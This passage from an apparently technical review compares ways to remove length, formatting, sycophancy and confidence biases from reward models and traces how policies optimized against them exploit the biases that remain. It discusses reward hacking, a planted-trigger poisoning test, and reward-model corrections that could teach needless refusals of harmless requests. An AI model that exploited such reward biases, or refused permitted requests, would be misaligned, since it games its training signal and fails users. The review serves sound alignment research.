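Hard accuracy on chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost equal to Easy accuracy, but on code it rose by only 0.3 points. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the weights depend mostly on length. Pairs with a longer chosen response tended to get lower weights, while formatting had almost no separate effect among pairs of similar length. RM-Bench's styles also differ in length much more in chat than in code.

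However, patterning's weights did not depend on length alone. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with weights based only on length. Its Hard accuracy reached 72.0%, but its Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and its RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. They acknowledge that they did not tune the strength of the length weighting, so a milder version might have worked much better.

### Tracing a failure to particular pairs

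Weighting pairs lets a developer look for the pairs that caused a side effect. With the three-loss target, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, and the wrong one is usually a short refusal.

Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, in which a refusal had lost to an answer more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole data set. The weight was negative for 27.3% of them, so training on those pairs rewarded the needless refusal. The bias correction had treated a sensible preference for long answers over refusals as a preference for length. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard was as large as before.

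The 15-loss version avoided this failure without a manual repair, but it did worse on RewardBench 2. It also reversed the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, or about 13,500, compared with 5.3% for the three-loss version. Many of the original labels were probably right, which may partly explain the 4.3-point drop.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench results to choose the target and strength, and also tested on RM-Bench. They consulted RewardBench 2 when making these choices too, so neither benchmark is an independent check. The 15-loss version gained 1.7 points on RM-Bench overall but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2, as one would expect if the weights partly fit the peculiarities of RM-Bench.

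Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful. The weights can be reused for other models, but the gains vary. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Patterning also provides evidence for debiasing pairs. The Skywork data contains 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, the collection in which an attractive but faulty response loses. On average, giving these pairs more weight would lower the loss on Hard in every subject area and raise the loss on Easy in every area except code. On Hard chat comparisons, their average effect was almost three times that of Skywork pairs in general. The OffsetBias pairs therefore push a reward model away from style, although this estimate comes from small changes around one trained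 model.

### Separating length from quality during training

Chen and colleagues' ODIN, from 2024, changes the reward model instead of its data. It has two output heads, the final layers that turn the network's internal representation into a number. One head isolates length and the other is meant to capture quality:

training score = quality score + length score

If longer responses win 59.6% of the pairs for reasons unrelated to quality, the length head alone can learn the resulting lead of 0.39. The developer then drops the length head and uses only the quality score. The training loss must also discourage the quality head from tracking length, because otherwise either head could learn the lead.

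Shen and colleagues had proposed a similar separation in 2023. They used a product of experts, which multiplies the predictions of two models, so that one can account for length and the other for what people want. Miao and colleagues (2024) instead added an information-theoretic penalty during training. In general, such a penalty limits what a score can depend on by raising the training loss when the model uses certain information.

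Separate heads have the same problem as balanced data. If longer answers in the data also contain more useful facts, some of the credit for those facts can go to the length head instead of the quality score. Debiasing pairs can avoid this if the rewritten answer adds only repetition. Wang and colleagues also point out that ODIN and similar methods require the developer to name the bias before training.

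### Correcting the finished score

A developer who can't change the reward model can still adjust its scores. The simplest method is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, an answer loses one point for every 1,000 characters.

Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a more flexible correction called reward calibration. They assume that each reward is the sum of an unbiased reward and a term that depends only on length:

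corrected reward = r(x, y) − b(length of y)

Locally weighted regression is used to estimate b. For a given length, it fits a trend to the rewards of many responses, giving the most weight to those of similar length. The correction can therefore follow a bias that grows quickly up to a certain length and then levels off, which a fixed penalty can't do.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both corrections with its own method, CIRM, which edits the network and is explained below. The comparison uses two existing reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM.

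| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
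| | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Calibration brought GRM close to the ideal of equal accuracy on all three splits, but it clearly overcorrected FsfairX, whose accuracy ended up 20 points higher on Hard than on Easy.

The reason may be that these corrections treat any trend of reward with length as a bias, which is the mistake of the naive method described earlier. In Fein and colleagues' audit, the newer models' rewards rose with length across varied prompts but not among answers to the same math problem. Subtracting the overall trend from those answers' scores would penalize length where the model had not favored it. Fein and colleagues warn that such corrections may therefore not carry over to best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt.

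The plain length penalty did surprisingly well. It changed FsfairX's accuracy by −6.0 points on Easy, +1.4 on Normal and +9.7 on Hard. Patterning with 15 losses changed the accuracy of a different reward model by −5.6, +0.6 and +10.2. The results look much the same on this benchmark, though the comparison is loose because the reward models differ. Patterning also needed thousands of hours of computation and a second training run.

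FsfairX also allows a rough comparison between the length penalty and debiasing pairs, because Park and colleagues used it to test OffsetBias. The resulting model scored 83.9% on Easy, 73.2% on Normal and 56.9% on Hard, as reproduced by Wang and colleagues. Compared with Shinoda and colleagues' figures for plain FsfairX, it scored 7 points higher on Hard, but 4.5 lower on Easy and 2.5 lower on Normal. The length penalty raised the Hard score by more and did not lower the Normal score. But OffsetBias mainly targets wrong answers that look impressive, and RM-Bench measures only part of that. On RewardBench, the pairs raised FsfairX's average over four categories by 4.7 points, whereas the length penalty raised accuracy in Shinoda and colleagues' test by 3.0 points. The averages aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that a length penalty can replace these pairs.

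A length penalty lowers the score as much for a useful fact as for a repeated sentence of the same length, and it does nothing about sycophancy or invented details. A developer also has to choose the size of the penalty for each reward model, since a one-point difference can be large or small depending on the scale of the rewards.

### Removing a direction from the network

Some features are hard to count in the text but can be recognized in the reward model's internal representation of a response. Just before the final step, the network represents the response as a long list of numbers, h, and the output head computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, w·h. The correction by Fein and colleagues removes the part of h that represents the unwanted feature.

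To find it, they collect responses with and without the feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions to the same math problems. They average h over each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. The correction then subtracts the response's component along p:

corrected h = h − (p·h)p

Suppose padding raises p·h by 2, and the output head's sensitivity to this direction, w·p, is 0.5. Padding then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the reward, as in the earlier exercise example. The correction removes this bonus because padding can no longer affect the reward along p.

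The correction works whether the reward model favors a feature or penalizes it. Fein and colleagues used the same procedure to reduce the old DeBERTa model's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' bias against them. Like training on ties, the procedure is meant to stop the feature from affecting the score. Accuracy didn't fall on the concise solutions, and it didn't fall significantly on RewardBench 2.

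The hedging direction came from pairs of answers that differed only in the audit's hedging prefix. After the correction, every reward model scored the direct version higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version higher where it had not. Rewarding all hedges would not have produced this pattern. It suggests that a general penalty on hedging had hidden useful information about whether the model could judge the answer.

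Fein and colleagues suggest that this method doesn't work well on sycophancy or the preference for particular models' styles because no single direction captures either bias well. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a reward model has to take the facts into account as well as the response. Removing a general "agreement" direction can't separate correct agreement from sycophancy.

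### Suppressing features and neurons

SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues (2026), uses sparse autoencoders to find the features inside a reward model that respond to Markdown formatting. The researchers identify these features by comparing versions of text with and without Markdown, then suppress them whenever the reward model scores a response. The method works without retraining the reward model, but it needs a sparse autoencoder for the underlying language model.

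Wang and colleagues report that the largest gain on RM-Bench Hard in their main test of six reward models was 10.3 points. That model's Easy score fell by 5.5 points and its average rose by 1.6. When Sun and colleagues picked the features from RM-Bench's own examples, the best gain was 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 from patterning with RM-Bench as its target.

CIRM adjusts individual neurons, the single numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Shinoda and colleagues took 500 examples from RewardBench and measured five features in each response: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the prompt. For each feature, they selected the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM replaces the activity of these neurons with their median values, so it no longer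 varies between responses.

Small score differences can decide which answer ranks higher. In one example, a long answer with bold type and several paragraphs contained the claim that a made-up "autumn hormone" turns leaves red. FsfairX scored it 0.016 above a short, correct answer. With CIRM, the correct answer scored 0.063 higher than the long one.

CIRM avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasize, but the table above suggests that it does so largely by changing very little. It raised GRM's Hard accuracy by only 1.9 points and slightly lowered FsfairX's. When the better response in RewardBench was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% with CIRM and to 85.1% with the length penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better response was longer, which seems acceptable given the gain.

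The best settings found in the search edited about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, fewer than one in a thousand, and about 21,000 in GRM. This may explain why GRM changed more. A neuron that correlates with length may also carry information about content, so editing more such neurons could do more harm. Shinoda and colleagues support CIRM more with results from language models trained on its scores than with these benchmarks.

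### Editing the output head

Liu and colleagues' *BIASREDUCER* changes only the output head, with separate changes for each new set of responses. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

1. **Learn to recognize the attributes.** The researchers train a small encoder on the difference between the reward model's representations of chosen and rejected responses. One of its outputs must track each attribute, using simple measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewrites that add or remove it.
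2. **Find a direction for each attribute.** The direction C describes how the representation h changes, on average, as the attribute increases.
3. **Choose the strength of each edit.** The rule picks the edit that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 ordinary pairs by more than two points.
4. **Select edits for a new data set.** The method ranks attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. It needs responses and scores but no labels. One version applies the top edit, and another combines up to four.

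The edit itself is

new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, this is equivalent to Fein and colleagues' projection along C. The new reward then has no linear relationship with the attribute in the data used to find C. With λ above 1, the relationship changes sign, so a model that rewarded length starts to penalize it. λ can be set as high as 2.

The encoder has a matching decoder, which contains its own direction for each attribute. Using the decoder's directions instead of C reduced the average gain on each of three benchmarks to about half a point. A direction that helps to reconstruct an attribute therefore won't necessarily remove it from the reward.

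### BiasReducer against fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two baselines that use training, on the same five reward models:

- **RRM-style fine-tuning** builds extra preference pairs from existing data with RRM's procedure, which borrows responses from other prompts.
- **Intervention fine-tuning** uses rewrites that change the same attributes as BiasReducer, mixed with ordinary pairs.

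The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points. The last row comes from an additional test in which a single edit, selected with the ordinary data, was applied to all three benchmarks.

| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-style fine-tuning | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| Intervention fine-tuning | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
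| BiasReducer, up to four edits | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| One fixed edit | +6.6 | +10.1 | +1.0 |

This is the most direct comparison between editing a reward model and training it on new pairs. BiasReducer has the higher average on every benchmark, but for several reasons this doesn't show that editing is generally better.

BiasReducer selected its edits using the benchmark responses, though not their labels, and could select different edits for each bias-specific subset of JudgeBiasBench. The fine-tuned models used one set of weights throughout. The last row removes this advantage by using a fixed edit, and the gain on JudgeBiasBench falls to 1.0 point, well below both baselines. The fixed edit still does better than fine-tuning on the other two benchmarks. Even without this restriction, BiasReducer did worse than RRM-style fine-tuning on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models.

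The RRM baseline is also adapted from the original method, which trained a ranking model on the enlarged data from the start. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned reward models that were already trained, and some biases may be harder to remove at that stage.

More seriously, these tests mostly can't show when the correction has gone too far. Arena-StyleConflict can't by design, and Liu and colleagues report Hard accuracy on RM-Bench but not Easy. For the Skywork-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters, a single length edit with λ = 1 raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 4.0 points, while the stronger edit that the rule selected raised it by 16.4. When the method combined several edits, it used λ = 1.5 for length, which turns a preference for length into a penalty half as strong. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a new bias in the direction that the benchmark rewards. The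 two-point limit on ordinary pairs restrains this but does not rule it out.

The attribute names may also be imprecise. For the same reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute on RM-Bench Hard, where responses differ in correctness, length and formatting but not in agreement with the user. A fixed sycophancy edit raised another model's Hard accuracy by 11 points. The sycophancy direction probably includes a good deal of general style, so these results do not contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that sycophancy resists linear correction.

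### Choosing between new pairs and the alternatives

If length is the only bias, the benchmark results give little reason to start with new pairs. A length penalty on the finished score is easy to test and undo, and on RM-Bench it performs about as well as far more elaborate methods. The case for new pairs is stronger when a bias depends on how the prompt, the response and the facts relate to each other. Debiasing pairs improved two of He and colleagues' three reward models on sycophancy, whereas Fein and colleagues' linear correction could not reduce it. These experiments used different models and tests, so a direct comparison on sycophancy would still be useful.

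New pairs are also easier to reuse, because a developer can add them to the training data of any later reward model. A developer has to estimate edits to a network again for each model, and the weights from patterning carried over well only within one model family.

| Approach | Must the developer name the bias? | New text | Retraining | Access to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing pairs | Yes, when rewriting responses | Rewritten or newly generated responses | Yes | Yes |
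| Borrowed responses (RRM) | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| Length balancing | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale curation (Skywork-V2) | No | Millions of preference pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Patterning | No, but a benchmark must measure it | None | Yes | Yes |
| Separate output heads (ODIN) | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Length penalty or calibration | Yes, length only | None | No | No |
| Linear correction (Fein and colleagues) | Yes | Contrasting examples of the feature | No | Yes |
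| SteerRM | Yes, formatting | Examples with and without formatting | No | Yes, plus a sparse autoencoder |
| CIRM | Yes, as a feature that can be counted | None | No | Yes |
| BiasReducer | Yes, as a list of possible attributes | Rewrites for most attributes | Only a small encoder | Yes |

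## What happens when a policy is optimized against a debiased reward model

Most of the results so far come from responses that predate the reward model's correction. A policy trained on the corrected model writes new responses, which may have features that the benchmarks hardly cover. For example, two corrected reward models could agree on every response in an audit set and still disagree about triple spaces, if no response in the set contains them. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on an audit set can distinguish a successful correction from one that makes the policy worse, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known.

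The direct test is to optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare their outputs. Few studies of targeted training data have done this.

### A small remaining bias can still take over

Corrections usually shrink a bias without removing it, and how much the remainder matters depends on the optimizer. Suppose that a share p of the original policy's answers are padded, that the reward model gives padding a bonus of b, and that padding is unrelated to everything else the model scores. The solution of the standard objective given earlier then implies

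new share = p·exp(b/β) / (p·exp(b/β) + 1 − p)

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If 10% of the original answers are padded, the optimal policy pads this many:

| Bonus for padding (b) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original) | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 (half removed) | 23% | 94% |
| 0.1 (nine-tenths removed) | 12% | 23% |
| −0.5 (overcorrected) | 4% | under 0.1% |

The amount of padding depends on b and β only through their ratio, so a developer who halves the bias can also halve β, and so optimize more, without getting more padding. But a developer who halves the bias and cuts β from 0.5 to 0.1 ends up with 94% padded answers, about twice as many as with the original reward model and β = 0.5. This can happen even if the corrected reward model scores better on a bias benchmark.

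Comparing reward models at the same β can also be misleading. Training on ties pulls scores together, which may shrink score differences in general, not only those caused by the bias. Under the formula, if all differences shrink by a third, a β of 0.2 acts like a β of 0.3. The policy then stays closer to its starting point and may look less hacked only because the optimization was weaker. Lamparth and colleagues also note that removing a feature from a reward changes the reward's scale, which affects the policy. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence avoids the problem, as does using best-of-n, which depends only on how the responses are ranked.

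### Early attempts with PPO

Singhal and colleagues, whose data on length bias appeared earlier, were among the first to change the preference data and then follow the effect through to a policy. They tried three changes:

- **Balancing:** making longer and shorter responses win equally often.
- **Truncation:** removing training pairs according to how confidently the reward model ranked them.
- **Augmentation:** adding pairs in which a response written for another prompt loses, much as RRM did later.

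A comparison of answer lengths before and after PPO training showed that none of the three changes reliably prevented longer answers in all of the settings tested. Most of the reward that PPO gained came from length, and the problem was traced mainly to the reward models.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how people measure progress. They replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, and the resulting policy still showed most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had produced. They measured improvement by using language models to simulate human preferences. Longer answers may have been better in some cases, but a judge biased toward length would produce the same result.

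### RRM and the length-controlled win rate

RRM, the method that uses responses from other prompts, has the largest reported gain. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with DPO using an ordinary reward model and another using RRM. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, the RRM policy scored 8.31 and the other scored 7.27. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the RRM policy had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the other.

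A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy's answers if they were as long as its opponent's. The version in AlpacaEval 2, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the policy's answer) = σ(a + c·d + g)

Here a is the general difference between the two models, d is a rescaled difference in length, c is the judge's sensitivity to length, and g accounts for prompts that favor one of the models. To get the final figure, the developers set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

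This removes the direct effect of length but leaves other biases in a. Suppose a policy's answers are slightly better than its opponent's, which adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. They are also longer, which adds 0.46 with this judge, and use more bold type, which adds 0.5. The raw win rate is σ(1.16) = 76%. Setting the length term to zero gives σ(0.7) = 67%, while the better content alone would give σ(0.2) = 55%. If the judge favors bold type, a length-controlled win rate therefore includes that effect as if it were quality. This is a realistic concern because GPT-4 Turbo showed a strong preference for bold type in Zhang and colleagues' test.

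The adjustment can also remove too much. If a policy's longer answers contain more useful facts, the regression may attribute part of the judge's preference for those facts to length. The raw win rate and average answer length should therefore accompany the adjusted figure.

RRM's 19-point gain is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it is weak evidence that tied pairs help, because leaving them out made little difference to the policies. Most of the improvement probably came from the pairs in which a relevant response beats a borrowed one, or from having several times as much training data.

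Liu and colleagues also ran a test with a planted bias. They added a fixed opening, "Sure, here is the response:", to some of the chosen responses in the training data. Best-of-n with an ordinary reward model then favored answers that began this way, and RRM reduced the effect. This test is easier to interpret because it requires only counting the openings, without judging quality. However, it covers only an artifact unrelated to the prompt.

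### CROME as n grows

Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME, which combines quality pairs with ties, through best-of-n sampling. For each of the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench, they sampled n responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT and used CROME, an ordinary reward model and RRM to select one each. GPT-4 then compared CROME's selection with each of the other two. The table gives CROME's wins and losses as shares of all prompts, and its share of wins when tied comparisons are excluded.

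| n | Against the ordinary model: wins, losses | Ties | Share without ties | Against RRM: wins, losses | Ties | Share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1%, 13.9% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 28.0%, 14.1% | 57.8% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 34.3%, 17.2% | 48.4% | 66.6% | 34.4%, 17.2% | 48.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 39.9%, 20.5% | 39.5% | 66.0% | 41.1%, 20.4% | 38.5% | 66.9% |
| 32 | 44.8%, 21.9% | 33.3% | 67.2% | 45.5%, 22.0% | 32.5% | 67.4% |

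CROME's picks win more often than they lose, and its lead over the ordinary model grows from 14 points at n = 4 to 23 at n = 32. Srivastava and colleagues take the consistent gains as a sign that CROME is robust to rare spurious features, which typically appear when n is large.

The last column of each comparison suggests a simpler explanation for the growth, which is that ties become less common as n increases. Among prompts with a winner, CROME wins about two-thirds of the time at every n, and the small changes are within the margin of error of two to three points. Two reward models choosing among 4 responses will often pick the same one, which presumably counts as a tie, but this happens less often with 32. If the ordinary model had increasingly overrated poor responses as n grew, it should also have lost a growing share of the comparisons with a winner, and it did not.

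A quirk that occurs in one response in a thousand has only a 3% chance of appearing among 32 samples. Best-of-32 also moves the output only 2.5 units of KL divergence from the original policy, by the formula given earlier. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further from the original and make a rare quirk common over many updates, so it remains uncertain how well CROME would resist stronger optimization.

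The comparison also can't detect overoptimization of the kind Gao and colleagues found, in which quality first rises and then falls. At each n, GPT-4 compared only the two reward models' picks. It did not compare picks at n = 32 with those at n = 4 or with an unselected response, so both models' picks could have gotten worse as n grew while CROME kept its lead.

Surprisingly, CROME beat RRM by nearly the same margins as it beat the ordinary model. If RRM picked much better responses than the ordinary model, those margins should have been smaller, which suggests that RRM had little advantage in this test. This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because Srivastava and colleagues trained their own version of RRM on different data. The measures also differ, since a GPT-4 judge without length control may penalize a policy for writing shorter answers, which a length-controlled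 win rate doesn't do.

CROME also did better on two tests that depend less on a judge's taste. On WildGuardTest, which includes harmful requests, attacks succeeded less often when CROME picked the response. This gap widened with n, while the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed similar. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, CROME picked correct solutions more often than the other reward models at every n.

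The math result is probably the most trustworthy of these because each problem has a known answer. It shows that CROME recognizes correct reasoning better, but the gain may not come from ignoring style. CROME's quality pairs teach the reward model to prefer accurate answers, which alone could explain the improvement. A version trained without ties would separate the two effects, but Srivastava and colleagues compare such versions on benchmark accuracy.

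### Adversarial pairs and longer training

Adv-RM comes closest to testing whether a corrected reward model withstands more optimization. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize policies against reward models trained with and without adversarial pairs. Policy training was more stable with the pairs, both in a synthetic setting, where a gold reward model defined quality, and with real preference data. Policies could also gain more reward before quality declined.

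This fits how the pairs were made, since training on them corrects biases that reinforcement learning would probably have exploited. But the search can miss a bias like length if both of its reward models share it, so stable training doesn't show that answers stayed concise.

Researchers can use the gold model to detect when reward and quality diverge, which a single comparison at the end of training can miss. However, the synthetic setting treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, even if they give too much credit to length or flattery. A policy can therefore look safe by those scores and still write answers that people dislike.

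Pathmanathan and Huang report that policies trained with REFORM's corrected reward model kept their quality. This is mainly evidence that the correction did no harm, and it doesn't show how these policies would behave under stronger optimization.

The table brings together the policy tests of methods that change the training data.

| Change to the training data | Optimizer | Baseline | Measure of the output | Result |
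|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, truncation and augmentation (Singhal and colleagues) | PPO | Policy before PPO, and PPO with unchanged data | Length and simulated preferences | No change reliably stopped the growth in length |
| Borrowed responses, RRM (Liu and colleagues) | DPO | DPO with an ordinary reward model | Length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench | 33.5% to 52.5%, and 7.27 to 8.31 |
| Quality pairs and ties, CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | Best-of-n on Gemma-2-9B-IT, n = 4 to 32 | Ordinary reward model and RRM | GPT-4's choice, harmful answers, refusals and correct math | About two wins per loss at every n, and better safety and math results |
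| Adversarial pairs, Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Conventionally trained reward model | Gold score in the synthetic setting | More stable training |
| Reward-guided failures, REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Policy training | Conventionally trained reward model | Quality of the policy's answers | Quality preserved |

The results can't be ranked because no two studies used the same policy, optimizer and measure. Adv-RM and the early PPO experiments are the most informative about sustained optimization, while CROME's results are more informative about choosing among responses from an unchanged policy.

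Zhang and colleagues' experiment with injected format biases, described earlier, shows that targeted pairs can change a policy's output through the reward model. But removing a bias may be harder than adding one, because debiasing pairs have to overcome a preference the reward model has already learned.

### When the judge shares the bias

Tests of a policy often use a language model to judge quality, and the judge may share the reward model's bias. For example, the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

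With such a judge, a successful correction can look like a failure. Suppose that correcting a reward model makes the policy less flattering in half of its answers and changes nothing else. People like both versions equally, so they choose the new policy 50% of the time. The judge picks the flattering version in 80% of the affected pairs and picks each version equally often in the rest, so the new policy's win rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%. If a change to the training data made the policy more flattering instead, the same judge would score the change as an improvement.

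Srivastava and colleagues trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by GPT-4, and also used GPT-4 to compare the selected responses. This overlap doesn't explain why CROME won, since all three reward models learned from that data, but a high win rate may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4's preferences. Human votes on a sample of the selected responses would help check this.

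Reporting the output's features alongside its quality makes these errors easier to notice. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two reference policies, under best-of-n or policy training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside changes in correctness. Their own policy experiment used a length penalty instead of new training pairs.

Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that optimization has little flattery to amplify when the reference policy rarely flatters the user. A developer who tested only such a policy could easily conclude that the reward model had no sycophancy bias.

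### Studies that stop at the reward model

Several of the most direct tests of targeted data did not train a policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, did not use their corrected reward models for best-of-n or reinforcement learning, but they conclude that targeted debiasing is "largely effective with existing alignment pipelines". Their data support a narrower claim, that the correction can be added to reward model training without much loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that RewardBench is only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will be downstream.

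Their results don't allow a reliable prediction either, because skew doesn't measure the size of a preference, so it can't be used as b in the formula above. The mean reward difference and the spread of rewards among a policy's own answers would be more useful.

He and colleagues write that their debiasing pairs reduce reward hacking, citing higher accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench. These benchmarks use fixed responses to test whether a reward model gives known tricks high scores, and a policy might find other tricks. A best-of-n test could show whether the selected answers contain less padding or false precision, and whether they have become needlessly blunt. It would need no further training, and a small version should be affordable, since He and colleagues say that all their experiments can run on a single 40-gigabyte A100 chip.

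The main experiments by Wang and colleagues measure only reward-model accuracy, so they don't show what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model trained with patterning, which reweights the existing pairs. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, patterning with three losses lowered Easy accuracy to 52.2%, little better than chance, so a policy optimized against this model could learn to refuse such requests. A policy test would also show whether resetting the weights of the pairs responsible for the drop repaired enough of the damage.

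The second weakness is in code, where the patterned model's Hard accuracy was still only 29.4%. An average over subjects hides this, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks could exploit it by making wrong answers longer and better formatted.

Tie training is a borderline case because Moya and colleagues trained language models, which are policies in one sense, but used DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Their tests also counted correct choices between two options instead of examining freely written answers. To find out whether ties also limit reward hacking, researchers would have to train a reward model on ties, optimize a policy against it, and count how often the irrelevant features appear in the policy's answers.

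## How correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction can remove a length bias and still make the policy more overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which reducing one bias shifts optimization pressure to another unwanted feature. This can happen because the features of a policy's answers are related. For example, answers that hedge are usually longer, so changing the score for length also affects how much the policy hedges.

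### Two linked features

Lamparth and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified policy whose answers differ in a few measurable features. Suppose that there are two, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The reward model adds them up with weights w₁ and w₂, and people value neither. If the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, optimizing the standard objective moves their averages by

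shift = Σw/β

With variances of 1, a covariance of c and β = 1, this becomes

shift in length = w₁ + c·w₂

shift in confidence = c·w₁ + w₂

Suppose c is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident, and the reward model starts with a weight of 1 on length and 0.6 on confidence.

| Correction | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
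| None | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Half of the length bias | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| All of the length bias | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Length overcorrected | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.85 |
| Both biases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the length bias makes the shift in confidence six times as large, although the weight on confidence stays at 0.6. Longer answers are less confident, so the reward for length had been offsetting the bias toward confidence.

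An audit of the corrected reward model would show zero weight on length and the same weight on confidence as before, so it would not reveal a new problem. An audit before the correction could have found the bias toward confidence, which is a good reason to measure several biases at the start.

The increase is even larger if the developer compares the two policies at the same KL divergence. In this example the divergence is ½·wᵀΣw/β², and removing the length bias lowers it from 0.38 to 0.18. Lowering β until the divergence is 0.38 again raises the shift in confidence to 0.87.

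The sign of the covariance determines whether removing one bias reduces or increases the shift in the other feature. If longer answers were more confident, with c = 0.5, removing the length bias would reduce the shift in length from 1.3 to 0.3 and the shift in confidence from 1.1 to 0.6.

The table also shows that a feature can change even when its own weight is zero, as length does in the third row. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a bias correlated with quality can grow under best-of-n sampling even when the reward model doesn't favor it.

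Some features of real answers are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval about 109 to 140), after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. Rewarding shorter answers could therefore also reward sycophancy. However, the link depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the researchers separately asked for only a verdict, siding with the poster had no reliable association with length.

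### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, with Skywork-V2-Llama-8B as the reward model. The training algorithm was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They subtracted a penalty for length:

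reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each value. As λ increased from 0 to 8, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of responses | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
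| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, with multiple-choice answers | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. With the penalty, the policy became more confident, but its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

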